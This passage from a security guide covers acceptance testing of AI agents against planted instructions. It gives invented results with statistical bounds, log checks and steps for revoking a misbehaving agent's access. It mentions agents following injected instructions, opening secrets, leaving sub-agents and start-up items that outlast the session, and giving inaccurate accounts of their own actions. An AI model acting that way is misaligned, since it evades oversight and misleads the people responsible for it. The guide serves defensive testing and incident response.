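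4. **Test the controls directly.** Have a tester attempt forbidden actions from inside the agent's sandbox, with the agent's credentials.
5. **Compare the logs.** Check the agent's log against the records of the mail server and other services, in both directions.

The fourth step is necessary because a good model may ignore nearly all the test instructions, leaving the controls little to block. In the invented results below, the agent tried to follow four of 50 instructions and the controls stopped all four. That is reassuring about the whole system but is weak evidence that the controls work, because they were tested only four times.

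| Measure | Result | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tried to follow a test instruction | 4 of 50 (8%) | 17% |
| Test instruction succeeded | 0 of 50 | 6% |
| Ordinary task wrongly refused | 3 of 50 (6%) | 15% |
| Agent opened a dummy secret during an ordinary task | 1 of 50 (2%) | 9% |
| Approval prompts per ordinary task | 0.8 | – |
| Extra time per ordinary task | 14 seconds | – |
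| Services' records with a matching entry in the agent's log | 388 of 400 (97%) | – |
| Actions traceable to the user's request | 340 of 400 (85%) | – |

The last row uses a measure that *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls attribution completeness, the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain of responsibility.

The right-hand column shows how little 50 trials can establish. If each attack had a 6% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of seeing no successful attacks in 50 independent trials. A company that sees none therefore can't confidently rule out a true rate of nearly 6%. When no attacks succeed, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 trials without a successful attack.

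The same calculation helps explain why Uber saw false alarms in practice despite a perfect score on 260 harmless tasks. That score is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%, which would mean more than 100 false alarms in Uber's 10,000 sessions a day.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the agent will face. Running five instructions ten times each gives much less information than using 50 different ones. Testers should also rewrite instructions that fail, as an attacker would, and report those results separately.

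The log recorded 97% of the actions, but if the 12 missing actions all came from one sub-agent, the log may be missing everything that sub-agent does. The company should find the cause before release, and repeat the test whenever the model, tools or permissions change.

### Cutting off an agent's access

If an agent misbehaves, closing its window may not be enough, because its sub-agents may still be running and anyone who has copied its token can still use that token. The following order suits most cases, but if the agent is deleting local files, the administrator should stop the program first, because disconnecting the laptop won't stop the deletion.

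1. **Block new access.** Disable the agent's identity, or block the agent at the credential broker. If it uses the bookkeeper's account, the administrator has to suspend that account, which also stops the bookkeeper's work.
2. **Cancel existing tokens and sessions.** Some services accept a token until it expires, even after an administrator disables the account. Most of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack still worked a day later because nobody had cancelled them.
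3. **Isolate the laptop.** Disconnect it from the network but don't wipe it, so that investigators can copy its records. Then stop the agent and everything it started, and remove any start-up items and scheduled tasks. The ones in Elastic's case would have outlasted the session.
4. **Replace exposed credentials.** This includes every password and key the agent could read, whether or not it used them. Do this from another computer, or the new credentials may be exposed as well.
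5. **Repair the damage.** Use the services' logs to find what changed, since the agent's own account of events may be wrong or incomplete.

Microsoft recommends rehearsing revocation and recovery. The acceptance test is a good time to do this, by measuring how long each service takes to block the agent after an administrator revokes its access.

When an employee leaves, the company usually has time to plan. It should first list the agents the employee owns, then give each one a new owner or disable it. Otherwise, an agent with its own identity may keep working with nobody responsible for it. On the last day, the administrator closes the employee's account, ends its sessions and cancels its tokens. The administrator should separately revoke any keys that work without the account, such as an SSH key that a server still accepts. The administrator should also delete or archive the agent's saved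 notes and transcripts, then try the old credentials to confirm that every service refuses them.
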